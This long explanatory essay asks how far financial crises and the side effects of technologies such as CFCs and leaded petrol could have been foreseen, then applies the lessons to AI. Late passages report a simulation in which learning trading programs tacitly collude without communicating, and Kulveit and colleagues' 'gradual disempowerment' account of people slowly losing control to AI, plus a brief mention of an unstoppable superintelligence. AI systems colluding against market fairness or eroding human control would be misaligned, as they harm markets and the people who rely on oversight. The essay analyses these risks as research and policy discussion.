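Long-Term Capital Management was an American investment fund whose partners included Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund bought bonds and bet against nearly identical ones that were slightly more expensive, so it would profit when the prices converged. The price gaps were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.8 billion of its own money and held assets of about $125 billion.

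On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and defaulted on some of its debt. Frightened investors around the world moved into the safest and most easily sold bonds, which were often the ones the fund had bet against. Price gaps widened in many markets at once. The fund lost 44% of its value in August, and by late September it had lost about 90% of the money it had held in January. Fourteen banks and brokers then put $3.6 billion into the fund, in a rescue that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised.

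Heavy borrowing turns small losses into large sales. A fund with $100 of assets and $96 of debt has $4 of its own money, so its assets are worth 25 times that amount. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the fund has $99 of assets and only $3 of its own. To get back to 25 times, it can hold only $75 of assets, so it has to sell $24 worth, almost a quarter of what it owns. Those sales push prices down further for anyone else who holds the same assets.

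Many banks and rival funds had copied the strategy, and they were selling too. The partners knew their own positions and had years of data on price gaps, but neither they nor their lenders knew how large the same bet was across all the firms that had made it. One partner, Victor Haghani, later compared the business to insurance. He said that selling more hurricane policies doesn't make a hurricane more likely, but that selling insurance in a market can help cause the disaster.

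In 1997 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described almost this mechanism in "The Limits of Arbitrage". They argued that people who use other people's money to bet that price gaps will close may have to abandon those bets when the gaps are widest, because their investors and lenders lose confidence. The paper named no fund or date, but it gave any lender who read it good reason to ask who else held the same positions.

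### The crisis of 2007–08

American lenders made many mortgages to people with poor credit, and banks bundled these loans by the thousand into securities. Investors who wanted safety bought the slices that would lose money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted. The safety of such a slice depends on whether borrowers default separately or together.

Imagine 100 mortgages, each with an 8% chance of default, and a slice that loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 27,000. Suppose instead that house prices fall one year in ten, and that each mortgage has a 35% chance of default in those years and a 5% chance in other years. The average is still 8%, but the slice now loses money almost every time house prices fall, or about one year in ten. Someone who studied the mortgages individually would find no difference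 between the two cases.

House prices began to fall across the United States in 2006. Many banks held securities backed by mortgages and paid for them with loans they had to renew every few days or weeks. When homeowners defaulted, lenders could not tell which banks had the losses, so they became wary of all of them. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their assets. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The next day, a fund that savers had considered as safe as cash reported that it had lost money on Lehman's debts. Savers pulled out of similar funds, so ordinary companies lost a source of short-term loans.

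In May 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, discussed the rising mortgage defaults in a speech and said he did not expect significant spillovers to the rest of the economy. He and most economists missed the link between the mortgages and the banks' short-term borrowing.

Some people saw the crisis coming, although it was often claimed afterwards that nobody had. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers that if banks came to doubt one another, lending between them could freeze and cause a full crisis. Robert Shiller warned the same year about American house prices. In a 2009 search, the economist Dirk Bezemer found twelve people who had publicly predicted a housing crash followed by a recession and had explained why.

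But twelve correct warnings mean little without a count of the wrong ones. If 1,000 commentators each have a 2% chance of predicting a crisis in a given year for bad reasons, about 20 will appear to have foreseen it when one comes. Nouriel Roubini, who became famous for foreseeing the crisis, had been predicting a recession since 2004, and a critic noted that his reasons kept changing. Several economists expected a crisis to begin with a collapse of the dollar, but the dollar rose in the autumn of 2008. Warnings can also come too early to be useful. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, Bernanke's predecessor, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in share prices. Prices doubled before they crashed, and even at their low in 2002 they were slightly higher than when he spoke.

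A group of British economists and officials, answering a question from Queen Elizabeth, blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the whole system. That criticism seems fair when applied to the weakness of the banks, which Rajan had described correctly from public facts. It is less fair when applied to the timing and size of the crisis, which hardly anyone predicted correctly. A reader in 2006 would also have had trouble telling Rajan's warning from dozens of others that sounded equally serious.

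### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* is the official inquiry, which the staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published that September. An edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives the sequence, in New York time:

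1. By 2:30 pm, bad news about Greek debt had unsettled the market. Offers to buy the E-mini, a contract that follows an index of 500 large American companies, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.
2. At 2:32 an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of similar size by the same company, partly by hand, had taken more than five hours. This one took twenty minutes.
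3. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began to sell them. Volume rose, so the program sold faster.
4. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to what they held. The price fell 1.7% in those seconds.
5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety system stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

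The program's designers had treated volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. If real buyers take 1,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 90, or 9% of the volume. If fast traders also pass 10,000 contracts a minute back and forth among themselves, the program sells 990, although nobody wants to own more contracts than before.

A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after a sudden price move. This is sensible for one firm, but when many paused together, few buyers remained, and some orders were filled at placeholder prices that firms had never expected to trade at. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the trades that were furthest from earlier prices.

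Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), examined the records of more than 15,000 trading accounts. They classified 16 of the busiest as high-frequency traders and found that these accounts traded roughly as they had on the previous three days, and that the relationship between their holdings and prices did not change when prices fell. Together with slower firms of the same type, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts, while the sale was for 75,000. Anyone with the records of those three days could have seen that these traders would not absorb such a sale, but nobody outside the company knew it was coming.

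Even with complete records, people took years to find part of what had happened. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Singh Sarao, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such deceptive orders.

Economists had foreseen this general kind of event. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, in which a sudden excess of sellers can crash a market without any bad news because keeping enough money ready to buy is too expensive. In January 2010, the SEC had asked the public whether many fast traders with similar strategies might cause large price swings. But no one could have used either warning to predict a crash on a Thursday afternoon in May.

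### How often forecasters see a recession coming

Three episodes could be unrepresentative, so counts of many forecasts are more useful. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts with results for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of 1,306 cases, or about 12%. For each country they used the average forecast of private economists:

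| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The five early successes all came in 2008 or later. Private economists foresaw none of the 70 recessions before 2008 by April of the year before each one. In January 2008 they expected the American economy to grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by about 3%. The IMF's forecasts were about as poor.

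These economists could have raised fewer doubts about their skill by predicting recessions more often, but they would also have given more false alarms. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack an incentive to predict more recessions, since a false alarm may damage their reputation more than a missed recession. But forecasters also missed strong booms, where fear for their reputation should not matter, so An and colleagues lean towards thinking that forecasters lack information. Forecasters also tend to revise their figures in small steps. Whatever the reason, a forecast of growth for next year is a poor guide to the risk of a recession.

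The IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of the slumps since 1988, even by the spring of the year in which they occurred, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019). In January 2020 it expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% that year, but it shrank by about 3% because of the pandemic. In October 2022, by contrast, a Bloomberg model put the probability of an American recession within a year at 100%, but none occurred.

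Accounting for connections between countries improves recession forecasts somewhat. Dovern and Huber (2015), in *Global Prediction of Recessions*, found that models of many economies together forecast recessions significantly better than models of one country at a time.

### Regularities in prices and bubbles

Samuelson's argument does not rule out forecasting how much prices will move. In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), Benoit Mandelbrot found that extreme changes in cotton prices were far more common than a normal distribution, or bell curve, allows. He also noticed that large changes tend to follow other large changes, in either direction.

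If daily changes in share prices followed a bell curve with a typical size of 1%, a move of 5% or more would happen about once in 7,000 years. The main American share index had eight such days in March 2020 alone. In the late 1990s, Parameswaran Gopikrishnan and colleagues found that large moves become roughly eight times rarer each time their size doubles. Under a bell curve, doubling a move from three times the typical size to six would make it more than a million times rarer.

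Since the 1980s, economists have used the clustering to forecast risk. One common formula, with invented but realistic numbers and moves in per cent, is

tomorrow's variance = 0.02 + 0.08 × (today's move)² + 0.9 × today's variance

In calm times the variance stays near 1, which means a typical move of 1%. After a 5% fall, the variance becomes 0.02 + 2 + 0.9, or 2.92, and the typical move expected the next day is √2.92, or about 1.7%. The formula predicts the size of the move but not its direction, so traders can't easily eliminate this pattern by trading on it, because they don't know whether to buy or sell the share.

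Bubbles also recur reliably enough for economists to produce them in a laboratory. In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams let volunteers trade a share that paid a random dividend at the end of each of 15 or 30 periods. In one typical version, the dividend averaged 24 cents a period for 15 periods, so the share was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each payment. All the traders knew this. Yet in 14 of 22 experiments the price rose well above the share's value and then crashed.

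Bubbles were less common among traders who had already traded in such a market, but Smith and other colleagues later found that experienced traders could produce new bubbles when conditions changed. Some bubbles may occur because traders are confused by a share that loses value on a schedule. When Michael Kirchler and colleagues described the share to volunteers in 2012 as a share in a gold mine that was running out, mispricing fell sharply. An economist who runs such a market can therefore expect a bubble more often than not and knows what makes one less likely, but cannot predict the period in which the price will peak.

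### Trading programs that learn not to compete

Some trading programs now learn by trial and error. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several such programs know an asset's true value. A program that buys heavily on good news pushes up the price and reveals the news, which reduces all the programs' profits. They would all earn more if they all traded cautiously, but each could gain briefly by trading aggressively.

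Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones in each program's estimates, and ρ sets how much weight future profit gets. The programs mostly pick the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes try one at random. They cannot communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate, but they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have in full competition.

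When there was little random trading and many other investors ignored the news, the programs learned to react to the last price. After a moderate move they traded cautiously. After a sharp move, which suggested that one of them had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while. Economists had described this kind of punishment in 1984, and the theory Dou and colleagues worked out beforehand correctly predicted the conditions in which it would appear.

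In noisier markets, the programs earned extra profits because they learned badly. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 6, with α at 0.5 and future profit left out. One unlucky loss of 30 changes the estimate for aggressive trading to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30), or −10. The program then avoids aggressive trading, so it rarely corrects the estimate. A lucky gain of the same size has no lasting effect, because the program keeps trading aggressively and corrects its estimate. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". A regulator looking for punishments would miss it, although it also makes prices less informative.

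Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without a secret agreement. This is a serious legal objection, since competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent, but the programs made extra profits whatever their behaviour is called. A more important limitation is that the Wharton study used simple programs in a simulated market. It shows that such behaviour can arise, but not that it has arisen on a real exchange.

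### How far the comparison with AI goes

Competition makes the direction of prices so hard to predict, and most AI systems face nothing like it. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published patterns that had seemed to predict share returns. Profits from the patterns were on average 58% lower after publication. They were already 26% lower in the years between the original data and publication, which suggests that some of the patterns had been partly luck. Thousands of people have read the scaling laws for language models, but nobody earns money by making a model's loss depart from the forecast, and developers still use the laws to plan. The difficulty of beating the market is therefore weak evidence that AI systems are unpredictable.

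The comparison works better for crashes, which come from links between the parts rather than from traders removing patterns. Copies of one AI model resemble the 100 mortgages. Suppose 1,000 copies each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, an operator will see about ten failures each time she runs them all, and can plan for them. If they all fail in the same rare circumstances, she will usually see no failures, but one time in a hundred all 1,000 copies will fail. Testing a single copy would show the same 1% failure rate in both cases.

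The exchange's five-second pause stopped the fall in the E-mini although nobody had predicted the crash, because its designers only had to decide beforehand how far a price could move before trading should stop. Limits on what AI agents can access likewise don't require forecasting a particular event. But such limits need careful design. During the flash crash, the separate pauses that firms had built into their own systems left almost no buyers for individual shares.

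## Side effects of new technologies and how far they were foreseen

An exchange can stop trading within seconds of a sudden fall, but people may use a new chemical for decades before they notice any harm. Nielsen attributes the harm from asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs to dangers in nature that people understood too late. This fairly describes CFCs, but in other cases somebody described the danger early, and the companies and governments that could have acted did not.

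### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 surprised the experts. Its yield was 15 megatons, almost double the top of the range its designers thought possible, which Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives as 4 to 8 megatons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

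Two scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, now reject the usual explanation, repeated by Nielsen, that lithium-7 was the cause. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) confirms that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Fast neutrons can split it and release tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuels the explosion. A paper published on the day of the test put the rate of this reaction at about a seventh of the modern value, although it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, another Los Alamos scientist had a figure within 8% of the modern value.

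But when Bates and Chadwick's laboratory recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, it found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. Livermore, a second weapons laboratory, got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers made some other mistake, perhaps about how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they say the real reason may never be fully understood.

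People believed the lithium story for decades because it linked two facts, that the designers had misjudged a reaction and that the bomb had been too powerful. Nielsen had to correct a similar story about the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which broke up in flight several times in the 1950s. The common claim that its square windows were to blame comes from a misreading of the accident report. Explanations that people find after a disaster can make it look more foreseeable than it was, or foreseeable for the wrong reason.

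Ignorance explains only part of the harm from Castle Bravo. Hours before the test, the commanders learned at a weather briefing that the winds had become less favourable and that some were blowing towards inhabited islands, but they went ahead.

### CFCs

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. In 1930 Midgley breathed some in and blew out a candle with it in front of an audience of chemists to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

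CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, and they drift up to the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone, the gas that shields the ground from that light:

- Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>
- ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom used in the first, so the atom can repeat the cycle thousands of times. A small amount of CFC can therefore destroy a lot of ozone.

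Midgley could hardly have foreseen in 1928 that CFCs would threaten the ozone layer. The first basic theory of how sunlight makes ozone appeared in 1930, and nobody could measure traces of CFCs in the open air until James Lovelock built a sensitive enough detector. Lovelock found them over the Atlantic, and in 1973 he wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the threat to ozone.

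Molina and Rowland's warning about ozone loss was correct, but scientists could not say how bad the damage would be. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that about 16% of the ozone would eventually be lost, then lowered its estimate to 2–4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. The earlier calculations had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the cold above Antarctica. Molina and Rowland had therefore made a successful pattern prediction, but no one predicted where the worst damage would occur or how fast it would come.

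Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in 1987, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921, Midgley had also discovered that tetraethyl lead stops petrol from burning unevenly in an engine. People had known for about two thousand years that lead is poisonous. In October 1922, a chemist at the US Public Health Service warned that lead dust from exhausts could threaten public health along busy roads. The fuel went on sale in February 1923, while Midgley was recovering from lead poisoning.

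In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive for petrol died after suffering hallucinations and convulsions, and dozens more fell ill. The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor and the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, argued against leaded petrol, as did Yandell Henderson of Yale. Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that, before the government noticed, nearly everyone would be using the fuel and would own cars that could run on nothing else.

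A committee then examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over several months. In January 1926 it reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and for about forty years scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson calculated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. American regulators began to limit lead in petrol in 1973. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead in petrol fell by about half and the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that exhaust from leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person.

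Few people in 1925 could have predicted that figure. But deciding to wait did not require predicting it, because the doctors had already identified the poison and how it would reach people.

### Years of ignorance and years of delay

Dates give a rough way to separate the two causes of harm in the four cases on Nielsen's list:

| Product | Sales began | Early specific warning | Ban | Years from warning to ban |
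|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | about 1930 | 1974 | 1996 (rich countries) | 22 |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1996 (US road vehicles) | 74 |
| Asbestos | about 1880 | 1898 (a British factory inspector) | 1999 (Britain) | 101 |
| DDT | 1945 | 1945 (US government biologists) | 1972 (US, most uses) | 27 |

Of the four technologies, only CFCs were on sale for longer before the warning than between the warning and the ban. Even so, manufacturers probably made more than half of all CFCs after the 1974 warning, because production had been growing quickly until then. So most of the harm in these four cases came after somebody had warned of it.

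The table overstates how much people knew, because a first warning is not proof. The factory inspector had seen workers with damaged lungs and sharp dust particles under a microscope, but doctors did not establish the link with lung cancer until the 1950s. Still, the European Environment Agency concluded in 2001, in the first volume of its reports on such histories, that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of information. Merton's "immediacy of interest" explains the delays in acting on warnings better than his "ignorance".

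Nielsen suggests that such delays are more likely when harm is slow, as with asbestos, or falls on people who did not buy the product, as with exhaust fumes. Markets provide much less protection against these harms than against those that customers notice quickly and can trace to a product, which companies have strong reasons to prevent. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years, partly because a crash is immediate and very costly to the airline.

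### Warnings that did not come true

All four products on the list turned out to be harmful, so the people who warned about them look wise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that companies introduce 1,000 products and 50 of them do serious harm. Critics warn about 40 of the harmful products and 95 of the harmless ones. A historian who studies only the 50 harmful products will find that critics warned about 80% of them. But someone who hears a warning at the time should give it only a 40 in 135 chance of being right, or about 30%.

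*The Population Bomb* (1968), a famous book by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines that decade killed a few million. The world's population has more than doubled since the book came out, but its growth rate has fallen by more than half.

New varieties of wheat were already spreading when Ehrlich wrote, so warnings like his can't be the main reason the disaster didn't happen. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich not only failed to foresee future knowledge but also underestimated a technology that already existed.

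In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over ten years. Simon won, and people often cite the bet as proof that pessimists are wrong about scarcity. But other economists later found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900.

Mistaken warnings can also do lasting harm. Fear of overpopulation helped justify the Indian government's campaign of 1975–77, in which officials pressured or forced millions of people to be sterilised.

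### How common false alarms are

The European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings* included an attempt to count false alarms, cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary. When the agency prepared the first volume, it asked industry representatives for examples and got no suitable ones. For the second, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and found 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms, which they reported in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They accepted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

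Only four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it feared the return of a crop disease, which came back but did much less damage than before.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- From 1977 products containing the sweetener saccharin had to carry a cancer warning in the United States, but it had caused cancer only in rats, in a way that seems not to apply to people.
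- American regulators were slow to allow companies to treat food with radiation, which kills germs.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the rest, no government had acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or a remedy would have created a new risk. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

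The count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and drew criticism the same year. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea but objected that the researchers had called many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. For example, they had treated deliberately cautious assumptions in regulations as measured facts. The Scientific Alliance, in an article on the Cambridge Network website, objected to the definition, under which a scare counts as a false alarm only if a government acts on it. This excludes the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, although that claim led many British parents not to vaccinate their children.

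Both objections are fair. If we leave out the unsettled and unregulated cases, four false alarms remain alongside roughly 29 real risks, and the share of false alarms rises from 5% to 12%. Even 12% isn't the chance that a new warning is false, because Hansen and Tickner started from complaints about regulation, mostly from four sources, rather than a complete list of warnings. They also suggest that regulators demand so much evidence that they seldom act by mistake. If so, the low count of false alarms reflects governments' caution about acting and doesn't show that most warnings are true.

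To decide whether to act on warnings about a new technology, a government needs to know how much harm it could prevent and what the precautions would cost, as well as how often such warnings are false. Suppose three warnings in ten are true, heeding any warning costs $1 million, and ignoring a true one costs $10 million. Heeding all ten would cost $10 million, while ignoring them all would cost $30 million. But if ignoring a true warning cost only $2 million, ignoring them all would cost $6 million, less than heeding them. A critic who is often wrong can therefore be worth listening to if the possible harm is large and the precaution is cheap.

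### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why even a careful government may act too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they can see the effects, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

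A calculation shows how quickly the problem can grow. Suppose the number of people exposed to a new material doubles every two years, and that those it harms fall ill ten years after exposure. When the first victims fall ill, the total number of people exposed is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times what it was ten years earlier. Even if the government bans the material that day, about 97% of the illness is still to come. In general,

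share of harm still to come = 1 − 2<sup>−(delay ÷ doubling time)</sup>

If the delay were only two years, the share would be 50%. Doubling the speed at which a technology spreads has the same effect as doubling the time its harm takes to appear. PreventionWeb summarises the European agency's view that people now adopt new technologies faster than before, often worldwide, so society may not recognise the risks in time.

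Leaded petrol fits only part of the dilemma. Henderson foresaw both the poisoning and the dependence on the fuel while change was still easy, but this made no difference, and change became harder, as he had predicted. American regulators made real progress once new cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the converters, so the car industry needed unleaded fuel too. Governments acted late on CFCs but found change easier than many had feared, because chemical companies could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, supported an international limit in 1986. How hard it is to change a technology depends on who profits from it and what could replace it, as well as on its age.

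### Small steps and their limits

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they can detect quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available. In practice, this means introducing a technology in stages, watching for harm and keeping the ability to stop.

In 1974 a group of biologists called for a pause in some genetic engineering experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The next year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed to resume under rules that were stricter for riskier work, which had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The feared epidemics did not come, and regulators relaxed the rules from the late 1970s. The fear had been largely mistaken, but acting on it required only a few years of extra care.

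When a technology is introduced in stages, the early stages can miss rare harms. The 1976 swine flu vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people, for every 100,000 people who received it. A trial with 5,000 people would have a 95% chance of finding no extra cases. Monitoring alerted doctors to the problem only when the programme had reached some 40 million people, some of whom had already fallen ill. Officials stopped the programme in December 1976.

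The same episode shows why waiting is difficult. According to Hansen and Tickner, one member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Since no epidemic came, that would have been the best choice. The head of the responsible agency and a few colleagues rejected this plan because distributing the vaccine would take too long. They had reason to worry, since large outbreaks in the 1957 epidemic began when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses.

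A policy of small steps can therefore fail if harm comes faster than people can respond, or if they cannot undo the first serious harm. CFCs remain in the air for decades, so scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only in about the 2060s, some seventy years after rich countries stopped making the chemicals. Castle Bravo's designers could not stop the explosion when it exceeded their estimate. In cases like these, people have to rely on a limit they established beforehand, as physicists did when they calculated that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere.

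Whether small steps can deal with the harms of AI depends largely on which kind comes first. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which soon repeated racial slurs it had learned from users. Nielsen argues that this public failure encouraged AI companies to develop ways of training models to behave better. He expects many harms from superintelligence to be harder to trace, because they would be slow, would have no single culprit and would come from the same knowledge as the benefits. Small steps would not work against a superintelligence that acted quickly and could not be stopped.

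### Forecasts about AI and jobs

Many people have tried to predict how AI will affect jobs. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. But the number of radiologists has risen by about 10%, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Forecasting what AI can do is not enough to predict employment, because radiologists do more than read scans, and cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them.

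Customer service looked like an easier case. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone" because of AI. A year later, Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, pointed out that outsourcing in the Philippines was still growing.

Worldwide, though, the number of call centre workers has begun to fall. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly figures since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. That comparison makes a general slowdown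 a less likely explanation, but Revelio Labs says only that the decline "coincided" with the rise of chatbots.

American figures are similar. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, reports official figures showing that the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 now. Altman correctly predicted a decline, but so far it has been much smaller than he expected. The official forecasters, who project a continued decline up to 2034, have been closer so far, though their projection would be badly wrong if the decline sped up.

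A second side effect was a shortfall in white-collar jobs. In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–19 trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall was easy to miss because, the researchers say, it came from companies not hiring people rather than laying them off.

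AI could reduce the number of call centre jobs without causing layoffs. Between 30% and 45% of American call centre workers leave each year, according to Contact Center Pipeline. A company with 1,000 workers that loses 300 a year and hires only 250 shrinks by 5% without dismissing anyone. Layoff counts would miss this decline, even if AI caused it.

The figure of 1.5 million is the gap between the 33.4 million white-collar jobs projected from the old trend and the actual 31.9 million, so it depends heavily on that trend. A slowdown in growth of about 0.65 percentage points a year after 2019, whatever its cause, would explain the whole gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3–8% below its average since 2021, while it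 hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This points more directly to AI, although the same industries may have hired unusually many beginners during the boom.

If AI is the cause, the greater harm may come later. Beginners do routine work partly to learn how to do harder work, so a company that stops hiring them may lack experienced staff in ten years. In poorer countries, call centres have been a common way into office work. Revelio Labs found that of the workers who leave for other jobs, only 10.8% move to better-paid ones in fields such as technical support and software. The Collingridge dilemma describes this kind of slow harm, and governments could look for it now by tracking people who would once have started in these jobs.

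### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues tried to foresee a much larger side effect in their paper "Gradual Disempowerment". They argue that people could lose control of their future through a long series of decisions that each seem sensible. This could happen without a machine seizing power, which is the event many warnings about AI describe.

Their argument starts from why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. People can vote and choose what to buy, but these institutions also need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI became better and cheaper at nearly all of this work, companies that kept human managers would lose to those that didn't, so competition would push companies to replace them. As wages shrank, the government would come to depend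 on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to voters. The companies could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to correct the economy through politics.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a country run by AI to countries funded by oil. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on its citizens' work, and many such governments treat their citizens badly. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The comparison suggests that a government's source of income matters, but that strong institutions can survive a change in it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and a country run by AI might not.

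Critics can also object that people would still own the companies and could use AI advisers to notice the danger and organise against it. Whether this works depends largely on whether countries or companies that slow down to keep people in charge would lose to those that do not, and on whether people would notice they were losing control while they still had enough power to reverse it. Small steps may be enough if harm builds up slowly and visibly, but if people lose the means to correct it along the way, the harm could become irreversible before it looks serious.

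Kulveit and colleagues, unlike Ehrlich, gave no date or number of victims, so events will not refute their forecast as quickly. It would still be wrong if AI took over most work and ordinary people kept as much influence over governments and companies as before. They propose watching for early signs, such as a fall in the share of national income that goes to workers. Such a fall would fit their forecast, but higher rents or weaker trade unions can also cause one. To tell these causes apart, economists would have to check whether the share falls most where AI has replaced the most workers, and whether governments there start to pay less attention to voters.
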